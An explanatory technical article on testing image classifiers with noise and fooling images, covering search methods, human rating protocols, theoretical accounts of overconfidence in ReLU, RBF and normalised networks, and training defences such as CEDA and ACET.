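One image made without gradients for 25 ImageNet classes scored higher on those class names than 97.92% of the real photographs of the classes. An image made with gradients outscored 99.92% of them. The gradient-free image also outscored 74% of the photographs in the other 975, untargeted classes. In an image search engine, one such image could displace the proper results for many different queries.

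CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, and Freiberger and colleagues found that moving these regions closer together was a partial defence. It cut the existing fooling image's figure from 97.92% to 1.28%, but a new search against the adjusted model produced a figure of 38.64%. As with retraining, testing only old images would have made the defence look much more effective than it was.

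In *SPOOK* (October 2026), Gupta, Pandya and colleagues applied the SPOOF idea to embeddings. The search starts from a white canvas, changes each channel at most once and keeps a change if it raises the similarity to one chosen target. They tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3. For DINOv3, the target was the average embedding of 50 photographs of a class. An attempt succeeded if the chosen target ranked first among 1,000 targets.

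| Model and target | Ranked first | Channels changed (mean) | Mean similarity, edited canvas | Mean similarity, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, class name | 94.1% | 0.29% | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| OpenCLIP, photo captions | 87.6% | 0.28% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| DINOv3, class average | 85.8% | 0.61% | 0.54 | 0.58 |

A change of 0.29% is about 440 channels, which appear as a few coloured dots on a white background. Blank canvases and randomly placed dots didn't have this effect, so the result depends on the search. DINOv3 learned from images alone, so the weakness isn't specific to models that connect images with language.

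### Choosing a search and a budget

Published budgets differ by orders of magnitude, partly because the tasks do.

| Search | Task | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| SPOOF | One ImageNet class | 50,000 |
| SPOOK | One target embedding | 50,000 |
| MAP-Elites with CPPNs, 2014 settings | All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 2 million |
| CMA-ES | One image for 25 captions | About 1.4 million |
| Differential evolution | One sparse CIFAR-10 image | Up to 1.5 million |
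| Differential evolution | The ten-pixel centipede | Up to 30 million |

The MAP-Elites total averages 2,000 queries per class, but the search covers the classes jointly, so a tester interested in a single class shouldn't expect to finish in that many. The last two rows show how much harder a strict pixel limit makes the search. Unless the test is about sparseness, it's better to let the search change any number of pixels.

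A comparison outside image recognition suggests starting with the hill climber. Gupta and Adami (2026), in *Can AI Detect Life?*, trained classifiers to recognise short computer programs that copy themselves. An earlier exhaustive search had listed every such program of that length, so they could check whether each confident answer was correct. In runs of 300 queries from random starts, the hill climber reached an average confidence of 100% without finding one real self-copier. Two evolutionary searches reached 87% and 99%, and a random walk that accepted every change reached 19%. The programs were only nine instructions long, so the ranking may not carry over to images, where direct evolution beat SPOOF on AlexNet.

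When a server limits queries, the tester can build images on a similar network and submit only the finished ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that two AlexNets trained from different random starts agreed on the top label for 64% of CPPN images, but both gave at least 99% confidence to only 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet agreed on the label for about 20%. These rates are far above chance, but a direct search succeeds much more often, so a failed transfer is weak evidence that a classifier is sound.

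With any search method, the tester should plot the target's confidence against the number of queries. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final confidence is a lower limit on what a longer search would reach.

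## Checking that the counted images are really rubbish

A confident "airplane" prediction is an error only if the image shows no airplane. A strong enough search can produce an image of one, so someone has to look at the altered images before counting them as failures.

### The check in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues published a grid of CIFAR-10 noise images, each changed by one gradient step toward "airplane", with yellow boxes around those the network called airplanes with at least 50% confidence. They included it to confirm that these were fooling images and that the gradient step had not drawn actual airplanes.

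In the same paper, a linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving each pixel by 0.25 in the most damaging direction raised the error rate to 99%, yet a person would not readily connect the pattern of changes with the difference between a 3 and a 7. A single step that adds such a pattern to noise can therefore raise a class's score without adding anything shaped like a digit.

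The check was informal. The people who made the images also judged them, and they knew which class to look for. The paper shows images for only one of the ten classes, "airplane", which was the worst case for the success rate but not necessarily for the visual check.

### When the search draws the object

Santurkar and colleagues used nearly the same procedure to make pictures on purpose. They drew a starting image from a Gaussian fitted to the target class, then followed the gradient to raise that class's score. This produced recognisable pictures of the class, which they describe as diverse and realistic.

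Changing static to raise a class's score produced pictures instead of altered static because the classifier was adversarially trained. An ordinary classifier can rely on any pixel pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. Adversarial training discourages reliance on faint patterns, because a small change to the image can erase them. Raising the class's score then takes visible changes, such as adding stripes for a zebra.

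The search could also move far from the starting image. For ImageNet, it took 60 steps with a distance limit of 40, compared with a limit of 3 for the altered pictures used in training. For CIFAR-10, the search limit was 30. If pixels run from 0 to 1, two unrelated uniform noise images are only about 23 apart, so the search could replace the starting image completely.

Counting every confident label from this procedure as a failure would penalise the classifier for recognising airplanes that the search had generated. Accuracy on real pictures is a poor guide to whether this will happen. The ImageNet classifier that produced these pictures labelled only 45% of real photographs correctly.

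Even when the changes to an image are kept small, someone still needs to check what it looks like. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) compared small image changes made using ordinary networks with those made using robust networks. The changes from ordinary networks hardly affected what people saw, but those from robust networks often made people see a different category that the researchers had picked in advance.

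The tester also cannot predict from a network's robustness how recognisable its images will be. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) altered white noise until a network's internal signals matched those produced by a real photograph. People then chose one of 16 categories for each image. When the match was at a late stage of an ordinary network, they scored close to chance. Images from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable images. Setting the search to prefer smooth images also made an ordinary network's images easier to recognise.

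A second classifier can't replace people in judging whether the object is present. Santurkar and colleagues measured their ImageNet pictures with the Inception Score, which is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently. Their pictures scored 259, higher than the 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But they did worse on a measure that compares generated images with real ones, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too.

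### Can people guess the label?

Nguyen and colleagues described some of their evolved images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without testing this on people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested it by showing 200 people 48 of the patterned fooling images, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other images. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

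Other experiments made the task harder. In one, people chose from all 48 labels at once, and 88% of them chose AlexNet's label more often than chance. In another, participants saw eight evolved images that looked like television static and picked the one that best fitted a label such as "robin", with five photographs of robins to help. They matched all eight images to the network's labels more often than chance.

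Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these results and ran new experiments. They objected that the 88% figure is the share of participants who agreed with the network, and that matching it on 2 of the 48 images was enough to count as agreeing. By this method, even blindfolded participants would show about 45% agreement. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance.

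They also tested how much the result depended on the answer options. One fooling image, which the network labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve. That label was easy to guess among random alternatives, so they instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have a similar feature. Across ten images, agreement with the network fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, with chance at 25%.

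| Images and task | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, two labels | 74% | 50% |
| Patterned images, 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Evolved static, pick one of eight images | 29% | 12.5% |
| Ten patterned images, four labels, random alternatives | 49.8% | 25% |
| Ten patterned images, four labels, similar-looking alternatives | 28.5% | 25% |
| Gradient-altered noise, pick one of three images | At chance | 33% |

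The experiment in the last row is the closest to a targeted noise test. Dujmović and colleagues started from independent random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 assigned the chosen class more than 99% confidence. Two hundred people then tried to pick out the image for that class, again with photographs to help. They did no better than chance overall, and they identified no single image significantly more often than chance. This is good evidence that a gradient search on an ordinary network can produce images that the network labels with near certainty but that people can't match to the class.

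Firestone reviewed Dujmović and colleagues' reply for the journal and accepted that this experiment showed chance-level performance. In his published review, he argued that the earlier study had claimed only that fooling images were not *totally* unrecognisable, a claim that even the reanalysis supported. Nguyen had written to him to agree that "totally unrecognisable" might have been an overstatement.

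The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, and neither measured quite what a noise test needs. Every experiment made participants choose an answer, and "none" was never an option. A person can think that an orange curve fits "volcano" better than "penguin" and still see no volcano. Zhou and Firestone similarly note that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. An image can therefore be rubbish even if people guess its label more often than chance.

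However, some of the evolved images do not meet the definition of rubbish. Dujmović and colleagues point to one that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence" and that does depict a chainlink fence, so it would be wrong to count that label as an error.

### A rating protocol

A quick look at the images is usually enough for plain noise, or for a small step on a network with ordinary training. Independent raters are worth the effort for any search on an adversarially trained network and for long searches that can change the image a lot. They are also needed if the quick look leaves doubt, as with the weight-decay network whose images began to resemble objects after 50 steps.

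There is a useful precedent in Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, who proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image that clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. At least three people would judge each image, any uncertainty would disqualify it, and the organisers would publish every response. A noise test needs images that clearly show *none* of the classes, but it can use much the same procedure:

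1. Choose the images at random from the confident ones, separately for each class. When Dujmović and colleagues swapped the most representative fooling images for the least representative ones, agreement went from well above chance to below it, although the network was equally confident in both sets. Hand-picked examples could support either conclusion.
2. Undo any whitening or normalisation and enlarge the images so that people can see them properly. If the screen can't show some pixel values, clip them and check that the classifier still gives the clipped image a confident label.
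3. Get at least three raters for each image, and don't tell them the classifier's label or how the image was made. People in Zhou and Firestone's static experiment improved with practice, so a researcher who has studied hundreds of fooling images is a poor choice.
4. Ask which class the image shows, if any, and say that a drawing or rough depiction counts. Offer every class name plus "none of these", and ask whether the rater is sure.
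5. Mix in real images of every class and untouched noise, in random order. Add noise to some of the real images so that raters can't treat grain as a sign that the answer is "none".
6. Write down the rule for ambiguous images before collecting any ratings.

A thousand class names won't fit on a screen, but raters can search for them. In a listening experiment, Feather and colleagues had people choose from 793 words by typing part of a word and picking from the matches. Example photographs help with unfamiliar names. Firestone suggested that some people may have avoided the label "lesser panda" because they didn't know what one was.

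The real images show which raters always click "none", and the untouched noise measures how often raters see objects that aren't there. In *A machine learning approach to predict perceptual decisions*, six out of seven participants classified an image of slightly blurred noise as a face.

With three raters, a workable rule is:

| Ratings | How to count the confident label |
|---|---|
| All three are sure that the answer is "none" | An error on a rubbish input |
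| At least two choose the classifier's class | Correct, so not an error |
| At least two agree on a different class | An ordinary misclassification, reported separately |
| Anything else | Ambiguous, reported separately |

This rule favours the classifier, because one doubtful rater is enough to remove an error from the count. Developers testing their own classifier should also report the error rate with the ambiguous images counted as errors.

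### What rating does to the reported rate

Suppose a tester alters 200 noise images to make a classifier label them "airplane". The classifier gives 100 of them that label with confidence above the threshold, so the targeted success rate is 50%. The raters then find that 80 of the 100 are rubbish, 14 show an airplane and 6 are ambiguous.

| Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 100/200 | 50% | Noise images that the search moved above the threshold |
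| 80/200 | 40% | Noise images that became confirmed fooling images |
| 86/200 | 43% | The same, with ambiguous images counted as rubbish |
| 80/100 | 80% | Confident images that are confirmed rubbish |

The tester should report 50% as the raw result and 40% to 43% as the rate after rating. The 80% is the share of confident images that raters judged to be rubbish, so presenting it as a failure rate would be badly misleading.

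The denominator of the confident-label rate includes only rubbish inputs. To calculate the rate for the altered images, the tester must also have raters check the 100 that stayed below the threshold. If all 100 are rubbish, there are 180 confirmed rubbish images and the rate is 80/180, or 44%.

Raters also make mistakes, and their ratings of the untouched noise help estimate how often. Suppose the rule also rejects 10% of the untouched noise as not clearly rubbish. If raters make the same mistake on altered noise and never miss a real airplane, about 89 of the 100 confident images were actually rubbish, since the rule would keep 90% of those, or 80. The rate would then be about 44% of the original 200 rather than 40%.

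In a larger test, raters can judge a sample. If 5,000 of 10,000 altered images get a confident label and raters confirm that 80 of a random 100 of those 5,000 are rubbish, the estimated rate is again 40%. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, almost all of it from the small number of rated images. Rating 400 would roughly halve it.

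## Why networks are confident on some noise and unsure on other noise

Networks with ordinary training can respond very differently to the same kind of noise. When Hein and colleagues tested two networks on blurred noise generated the same way, average confidence was 46% for the MNIST network and 82.5% for the CIFAR-10 network. Confidence can also rise or fall depending on how the input changes. Hein and colleagues proved that it approaches 100% as an input is scaled up, while later experiments found that predictions drift toward a cautious guess as inputs become less like the training data.

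### A linear score grows with distance

In a linear classifier, doubling the strength of the noise also doubles the part of each class score that comes from the pixels, so the gaps between scores roughly double too. Softmax turns larger gaps into more extreme probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that any point far from the data is enough to find a confident error in a linear model, and that longer input vectors give more confidence.

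Suppose the gap between the logits of two classes on noise has a bell-shaped distribution, centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Confidence above 90% requires a gap of more than 2.2 in either direction.

| Noise strength | Standard deviation of the gap | Noise with confidence above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3% |
| Doubled | 2 | 27% |
| Four times | 4 | 58% |
| Eight times | 8 | 78% |

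The noise contains no more evidence for either class at the bottom of the table than at the top.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave much like linear models because their designers chose nearly linear units to make training easier. They took an image of a "4", moved it in the direction given by the sign of a gradient and plotted the ten logits against the distance moved. The logits followed straight lines with occasional bends, and the predictions became extreme as the image turned into rubbish. The experiment used one image and a direction chosen to cause errors, so it doesn't show how often random noise would produce the same behaviour.

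Linearity also doesn't explain how badly a particular network fails. The deep network in the 2014 MNIST test made far more confident errors on static than the linear classifier did.

### Why ReLU networks approach certainty

Hein and colleagues turned the linear explanation into a theorem about networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula with added constants:

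$$f(x) = Vx + a.$$

The matrix $V$ has one row of weights per class. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ on–off patterns, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. Convolutions, residual connections and max or average pooling also fit this description.

The theorem takes almost any input $x$ and multiplies it by a growing number $\alpha$. The confidence in some class then tends to 1. The proof has three steps:

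1. The points $\alpha x$ form a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region can't return. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one.
2. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,v_k^\top x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. The class with the largest $v_k^\top x$ pulls ahead of every other class in proportion to $\alpha$, whatever the constants are.
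3. The confidence in that class is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k-v_l)^\top x + a_l-a_k}}.$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, so the confidence approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no region's $V$ has two identical rows. If two leading classes had the same row, the gap between them would stay constant and neither could reach 100%. Two different rows can still tie for particular inputs, but these make up a negligible share of all directions, which is why the theorem is stated for "almost any" input. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and say it would hardly ever fail in a trained network unless the output was constant anyway. The output is constant, for example, if every unit in one layer switches off and no connection bypasses the layer, because all the rows of $V$ are then zero and only the constants remain.

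With temperature scaling, a correction that divides all the logits by a fixed number after training, the network still reaches the same confidence, but the input vector has to be longer.

Smoother units don't necessarily avoid this either. Many newer networks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is nearly flat for large negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the outputs of 14 networks grew without limit on both sides, because each network contained some units active on the left and others active on the right. These networks predicted a number rather than a class, but the same growth in a classifier's logits would produce extreme confidence.

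One proposed remedy is to average predictions over many plausible sets of weights instead of using a single set. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence mainly to ignoring uncertainty about the weights. The average logit gap and the uncertainty about it both grow in proportion to $\alpha$. With two classes, the confidence therefore settles at a constant below 1, as *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) explains. That constant may be well above 50%, so the network could still fail a noise test.

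### Why RBF networks become unsure

The RBF networks mentioned earlier behave in the opposite way, because their scores depend on distance from stored points. In the version Hein and colleagues analysed, the stored points are the training images $x_l$, and the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}.$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training image, $K$ the number of classes and $A$ the largest total difference between two classes' coefficients, $\sum_l|\alpha_{jl}-\alpha_{kl}|$. No two logits can then differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$, which vanishes as $r$ grows. The theorem guarantees that every class probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ whenever

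$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}\right).$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $A = 100$, every probability is between 9% and 11% when the input is at least 8.3 from all the training images. Standard Gaussian noise is much farther away, about 29.5 from the MNIST digits. Multiplying $A$ by ten raises the required distance only to 9.6.

Such networks are hard to train to classify well. Goodfellow and colleagues measured an average confidence of only 60.6% on real digits for a shallow RBF network. They also tried deeper versions, but every model with enough of this distance-based suppression to resist adversarial examples had a high error rate on its training set.

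### Enlarging noise until the network is certain

Hein and colleagues measured how far along the ray networks become certain. They multiplied uniform noise images by increasing factors until each network reached 99.9% confidence, then took the median factor over 10,000 trials. In a second experiment, they clipped the scaled noise to valid pixel values and counted how often confidence exceeded 95%. The third column of the table shows what share of the image would be at full brightness after clipping at the median factor.

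| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Values at full brightness after clipping | Clipped images above 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 33% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 96% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 90% | 99.8% |

On MNIST, enlarging uniform noise by 1.5 gives it a length of about 24, which is shorter than the standard Gaussian noise used in 2014. On CIFAR-10, the enlarged noise has a length of about 260, while a completely white image, the longest valid one, has a length of 55. The theorem therefore describes noise that a tester might plausibly use on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the noise it describes is too large to store in an image file.

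Hein and colleagues ran the same experiment on networks they had trained to be unsure about noise. Three of the four networks still reached 99.9% confidence, at median factors between 9.9 and 49.8. For the MNIST network, the median factor was about $3 \times 10^{15}$, so the theorem still held but had no practical importance there.

The theorem guarantees that the network becomes certain at some $\alpha$ but gives no upper limit on $\alpha$, so it doesn't establish what happens within the valid pixel range. A ray of images leaves that range as soon as its brightest pixel passes 1, which may happen long before the ray enters its last region. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the theorem doesn't apply directly to images.

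Confident errors are also common on the clipped images, which stay within the range, but for a different reason. Clipping takes the image off the ray. At the median factor for CIFAR-10, it leaves a mostly bright picture with dark and coloured specks, and the network's confidence depends on its response to that pattern.

### Drift toward the best guess without an image

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) challenged the view that unfamiliar inputs generally produce overconfident answers. It compared networks' predictions with the "optimal constant solution", the best single answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, this answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. With ten equally common classes, that is 10% each, which is also the correct output in a noise test.

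It matters here that the classes are equally common in the training data. If 60% of the training images show one class, a network that falls back completely on the class frequencies in the training data gives that class a probability of 0.6 on noise, and a tester using a threshold of 0.5 counts this as a confident error.

The experiments covered eight datasets of photographs, medical images, faces and product reviews, with convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a set of test images was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training images. A score of 0.5 meant the two sets were indistinguishable, and 1 meant perfect separation. As this score rose, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to the best guess. This happened with three training objectives, including one where the network predicts both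 a number and its own uncertainty. In that case the predicted uncertainty grew, so the drift isn't just all outputs getting smaller.

Most of these inputs were far less extreme than pure noise. They included sketches of ImageNet objects, rotated digits and photographs of cars with noise added. The score also can't rank different kinds of static, because all of them should be easy to separate from photographs and so score close to 1.

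Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how the network's layers process unfamiliar images. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds constants called biases. After training, the weight matrices respond strongly only to a limited set of feature patterns, which real images produce. Unfamiliar images produce features that match these patterns less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases account for more of the output.

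Smaller final features make the network less confident. Suppose the biases are equal and a real image gives one of ten classes a logit 8 higher than each of the others, for a confidence of 99.7%. If the final features shrink to half their size, the lead falls to 4 and the confidence to 86%. At a quarter of their size, the lead is 2 and the confidence is 45%.

Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks support both parts of this explanation. The signal in later layers weakened as Kang and colleagues added more rotation or noise. When they replaced the signal at a late layer with zeros, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the best guess. The signal also weakened in a larger ImageNet network tested on sketches and artistic renditions.

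The theory covers the simplified case of deep ReLU networks with two classes, trained in infinitely small steps. Training pushes each weight matrix toward responding to a single feature pattern, so an input that doesn't match the pattern at any one layer can produce only a small output. If the network has a final bias, the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary determine it. The bias matches the best guess when those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

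Two papers support parts of this account. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) found that, early in training, bias terms drive networks toward the best single output to give for every input. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) gives formal evidence that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce features at right angles to those of familiar ones.

Kang and colleagues also used the drift to make a network abstain. They trained it to predict the reward for each choice, which was +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to photographs of cars, the predictions approached these values and the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the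 right answer in its training data.

### Where the drift fails

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions that matter for noise tests. They altered MNIST digits with one gradient-sign step to cause errors. The altered digits were less familiar than the originals by the researchers' score, yet the predictions moved farther from the best guess. The features were also larger than for ordinary digits in every layer they measured. Kang and colleagues suggest that the gradient step had made the input match the network's weights more closely.

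The other exception involved a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its predictions toward the best guess. Adding impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, moved its predictions away from that guess, strengthened the features and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

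They don't know which properties of an unfamiliar input make the drift reliable. Pure noise provides further counterexamples. In the 2026 tests described earlier, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks averaged 87.5% confidence on uniform noise, far from the best guess of 10%. MNIST networks averaged 27.2%, which is much closer.

### Length, texture and search

A ReLU network without biases shows how the theorem and the drift can both be right. Multiplying its input by $\alpha$ multiplies every logit by $\alpha$, so

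$$f(x) = \|x\|\; f\!\left(\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right).$$

The logits equal the input's length times the network's response to the same pattern scaled to length 1. Hein and colleagues keep the pattern fixed and let the length grow without limit. In their theory, Kang and colleagues limit the length and consider patterns that the weights respond to weakly.

Noise that matches a class only weakly can still get a confident prediction if its length is large enough. Suppose a real image gives one of ten classes a lead of 8, and a certain noise pattern produces only a tenth of that response at the same length. The lead on the noise is 0.8 and the confidence is about 20%. If the noise is three times as long, like standard Gaussian noise on MNIST, the lead is 2.4 and the confidence is 55%. At ten times the length, the lead is 8 again and the confidence is 99.7%.

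Texture affects how strong the match is. Grain, soft patches and scattered specks produce different features even when their brightness and contrast are the same. If a network has learned that fine grain is evidence for one of its classes, static may produce strong features even if its image vector is not unusually long. The face network's response to impulse noise is probably an example.

The design of convolutional networks may also explain why a network often gives the same answer to every image of one kind of noise. Many of these networks end by averaging each feature over all positions in the image. When the pixels are independent, every part of the image has the same statistics, so the averages hardly differ from one noise image to the next. The network then produces nearly the same logits for all of them, and the kind of noise determines whether those logits give a confident prediction.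 This would explain why the CIFAR-10 networks in *What do CNN neurons learn* labelled nearly all random noise "bird".

Unlike plain noise, a deliberate search targets changes that the weights respond to strongly. Hein and colleagues started from noise images and searched within 0.3 of each one's pixel values for the image that the network classified most confidently. Average confidence reached 100% for ordinary networks on all four datasets, including the MNIST network that had started at 46%. Low confidence on plain noise therefore doesn't show that a network will remain unsure after a search.

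### Normalisation layers and transformers

Layer normalisation can stop the logits from growing along a ray. It subtracts the mean from a layer's signals and divides them by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the signals by ten doesn't change its output. Suppose a network applies it after a first layer that computes $Wx + b$. As the input grows, the constant $b$ matters less, and the normalised signals approach a limit that depends only on the input's pattern. In most directions, the logits then level off.

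Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a more general version for infinitely wide networks that predict a number. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make predictions grow without limit, but a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the average prediction over random starting weights bounded for every input. Small networks with two hidden layers behaved the same way when trained on simple curves. Outside the training range, those without normalisation continued the local trend, while those with it soon levelled off.

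The guarantee depends on how training finds the weights. Ziomek and colleagues also show that a network with layer normalisation can have weights that fit the training data perfectly and still give outputs of unlimited size on other inputs.

Bounded logits don't imply low confidence. With ten classes, the network is 99.9% confident if its top logit exceeds each of the others by 9.1. The bound that Ziomek and colleagues derive grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so for 60,000 digits it could easily allow such a lead. Layer normalisation removes one cause of confident errors on very long noise vectors, but it doesn't guarantee low confidence.

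Batch normalisation doesn't provide the same protection. After training it uses stored values, so it only multiplies its input by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers to it, and the theorem for ReLU networks still applies.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two results differently. They say that softmax outputs can't diverge, that normalisation bounds the signals, and that unlimited growth is therefore a problem for networks that predict numbers without normalisation. This is a reasonable account of prediction errors in regression, but it doesn't work for a noise test, which counts a softmax probability that reaches 1 on noise as a failure even though it can't go higher. Normalisation can't explain the difference between the two results either, because Kang and colleagues found similar shrinking features in networks with no normalisation, with batch normalisation and with layer normalisation.

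Rocha and colleagues argue that transformers share the weaknesses of simpler networks because every block contains an ordinary feed-forward network. But transformers apply layer normalisation throughout, and in many designs it comes just before the feed-forward network, so multiplying the pixel values doesn't enlarge the signals that network receives in the same proportion. The remaining risk is that a noise pattern resembles something the network has learned. In the SPOOF experiments, the search fooled the vision transformer for every ImageNet class despite normalisation.

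Two recent results on transformers outside image recognition are relevant. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing layer normalisation made GPT-2 language models noticeably overconfident. The tests used text, not noise, but they suggest that these layers can regulate a transformer's confidence. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues argue informally that attention-based models that classify rows of a table are less certain of their predictions on shifted data than on familiar data, which would fit the drift toward caution. Their theorem about detecting shifted data covers only extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they checked it. Like the ReLU theorem, it may not apply to the inputs that occur in practice.

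### What a sweep of noise levels can show

A tester can check these explanations on a particular network by changing one property of the noise at a time.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, from zero to far beyond the pixel range | The noise pattern | Logit gaps eventually follow straight lines in a ReLU network and level off with layer normalisation |
| Proportion of noise mixed into a photograph | Average brightness and contrast | If predictions drift, late features shrink and the probabilities approach the class shares |
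| Texture, from fine grain to soft patches | Average brightness and contrast | If texture matters, confidence or the favoured class changes |
| Number of search steps | The starting noise and the distance limit | Confidence rises and late features probably strengthen |

The noise in the first sweep has to be unclipped, because clipping changes its pattern as well as its strength. Plotting the logit gaps helps, since confidence can look flat near 100% while the gaps are still growing.

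The second sweep needs some care. Simply adding more and more noise to a photograph makes it both less familiar and longer, so a drift toward caution and a growth in logits could cancel out. To keep the length steady, the tester can subtract the photograph's average brightness $m$ to get $c$, draw noise $n$ with mean zero and the same length as $c$, and form

$$x = m + c\cos\theta + n\sin\theta.$$

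The mixture is the photograph at $\theta = 0°$ and pure noise at 90°. Random noise is nearly at right angles to any picture, so the mixtures in between have almost the same contrast. A few pixels may fall outside the valid range, so the tester should check that clipping them makes little difference.

Testers should run each sweep to its end, because an early trend may not last. In *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing* (2025), the entropy of conventional networks' predictions rose at low noise levels, as expected from the drift. With speckle noise added to radio and speech data, the entropy stopped rising at a noise level of about 0.6.

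## Training a classifier to pass the test

The most direct way to make a classifier pass a noise test is to train it on noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, a maxout network's error rate on Gaussian noise fell to 0%, with no loss of accuracy on real images. But altering the same kind of noise with a single gradient-sign step still fooled the network.

A separate experiment in the same paper suggests why. An ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% of MNIST digits after a gradient-sign step of 0.25. Training on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on gradient-altered digits reduced it to 17.9%. Random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, as in the linear example earlier, so random samples almost never include the change that a search would find. The same reasoning applies when the starting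 image is noise instead of a digit.

### Low confidence on noise and around it

Hein and colleagues turned these two kinds of training into methods for noise. The simpler one, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), mixes noise images into the training data and penalises the network's confidence on them. For training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and random noise images $Z$, training minimises

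$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\ln p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_k \ln p_k(Z)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, and the second is the logarithm of the network's confidence on noise. With ten classes, the second term is 0 when the network is certain and about −2.3 when all the probabilities are equal, so more even probabilities on noise lower the loss.

Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) replaces each noise image with the worst image near it:

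$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\ln p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_k \ln p_k(u)\Big].$$

The condition under the first maximum keeps each pixel of $u$ within $\epsilon$ of the same pixel of $Z$. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with a gradient search.

Hein and colleagues used the blurred noise described earlier. They set $\lambda = 1$, so noise made up half of every batch, and $\epsilon = 0.3$ for all four datasets. The search took 40 steps of 0.0075 during training and 200 steps during testing. They used weight decay for all the networks, including the ordinary ones, so the comparison isolates the effect of the noise.

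The first row of the table gives test error, and the other rows give mean maximal confidence in percent. Each cell lists the values for the ordinary network, CEDA and ACET, in that order.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.51 / 0.74 / 0.66 | 3.53 / 3.50 / 3.52 | 8.87 / 8.87 / 8.44 | 31.97 / 32.74 / 32.24 |
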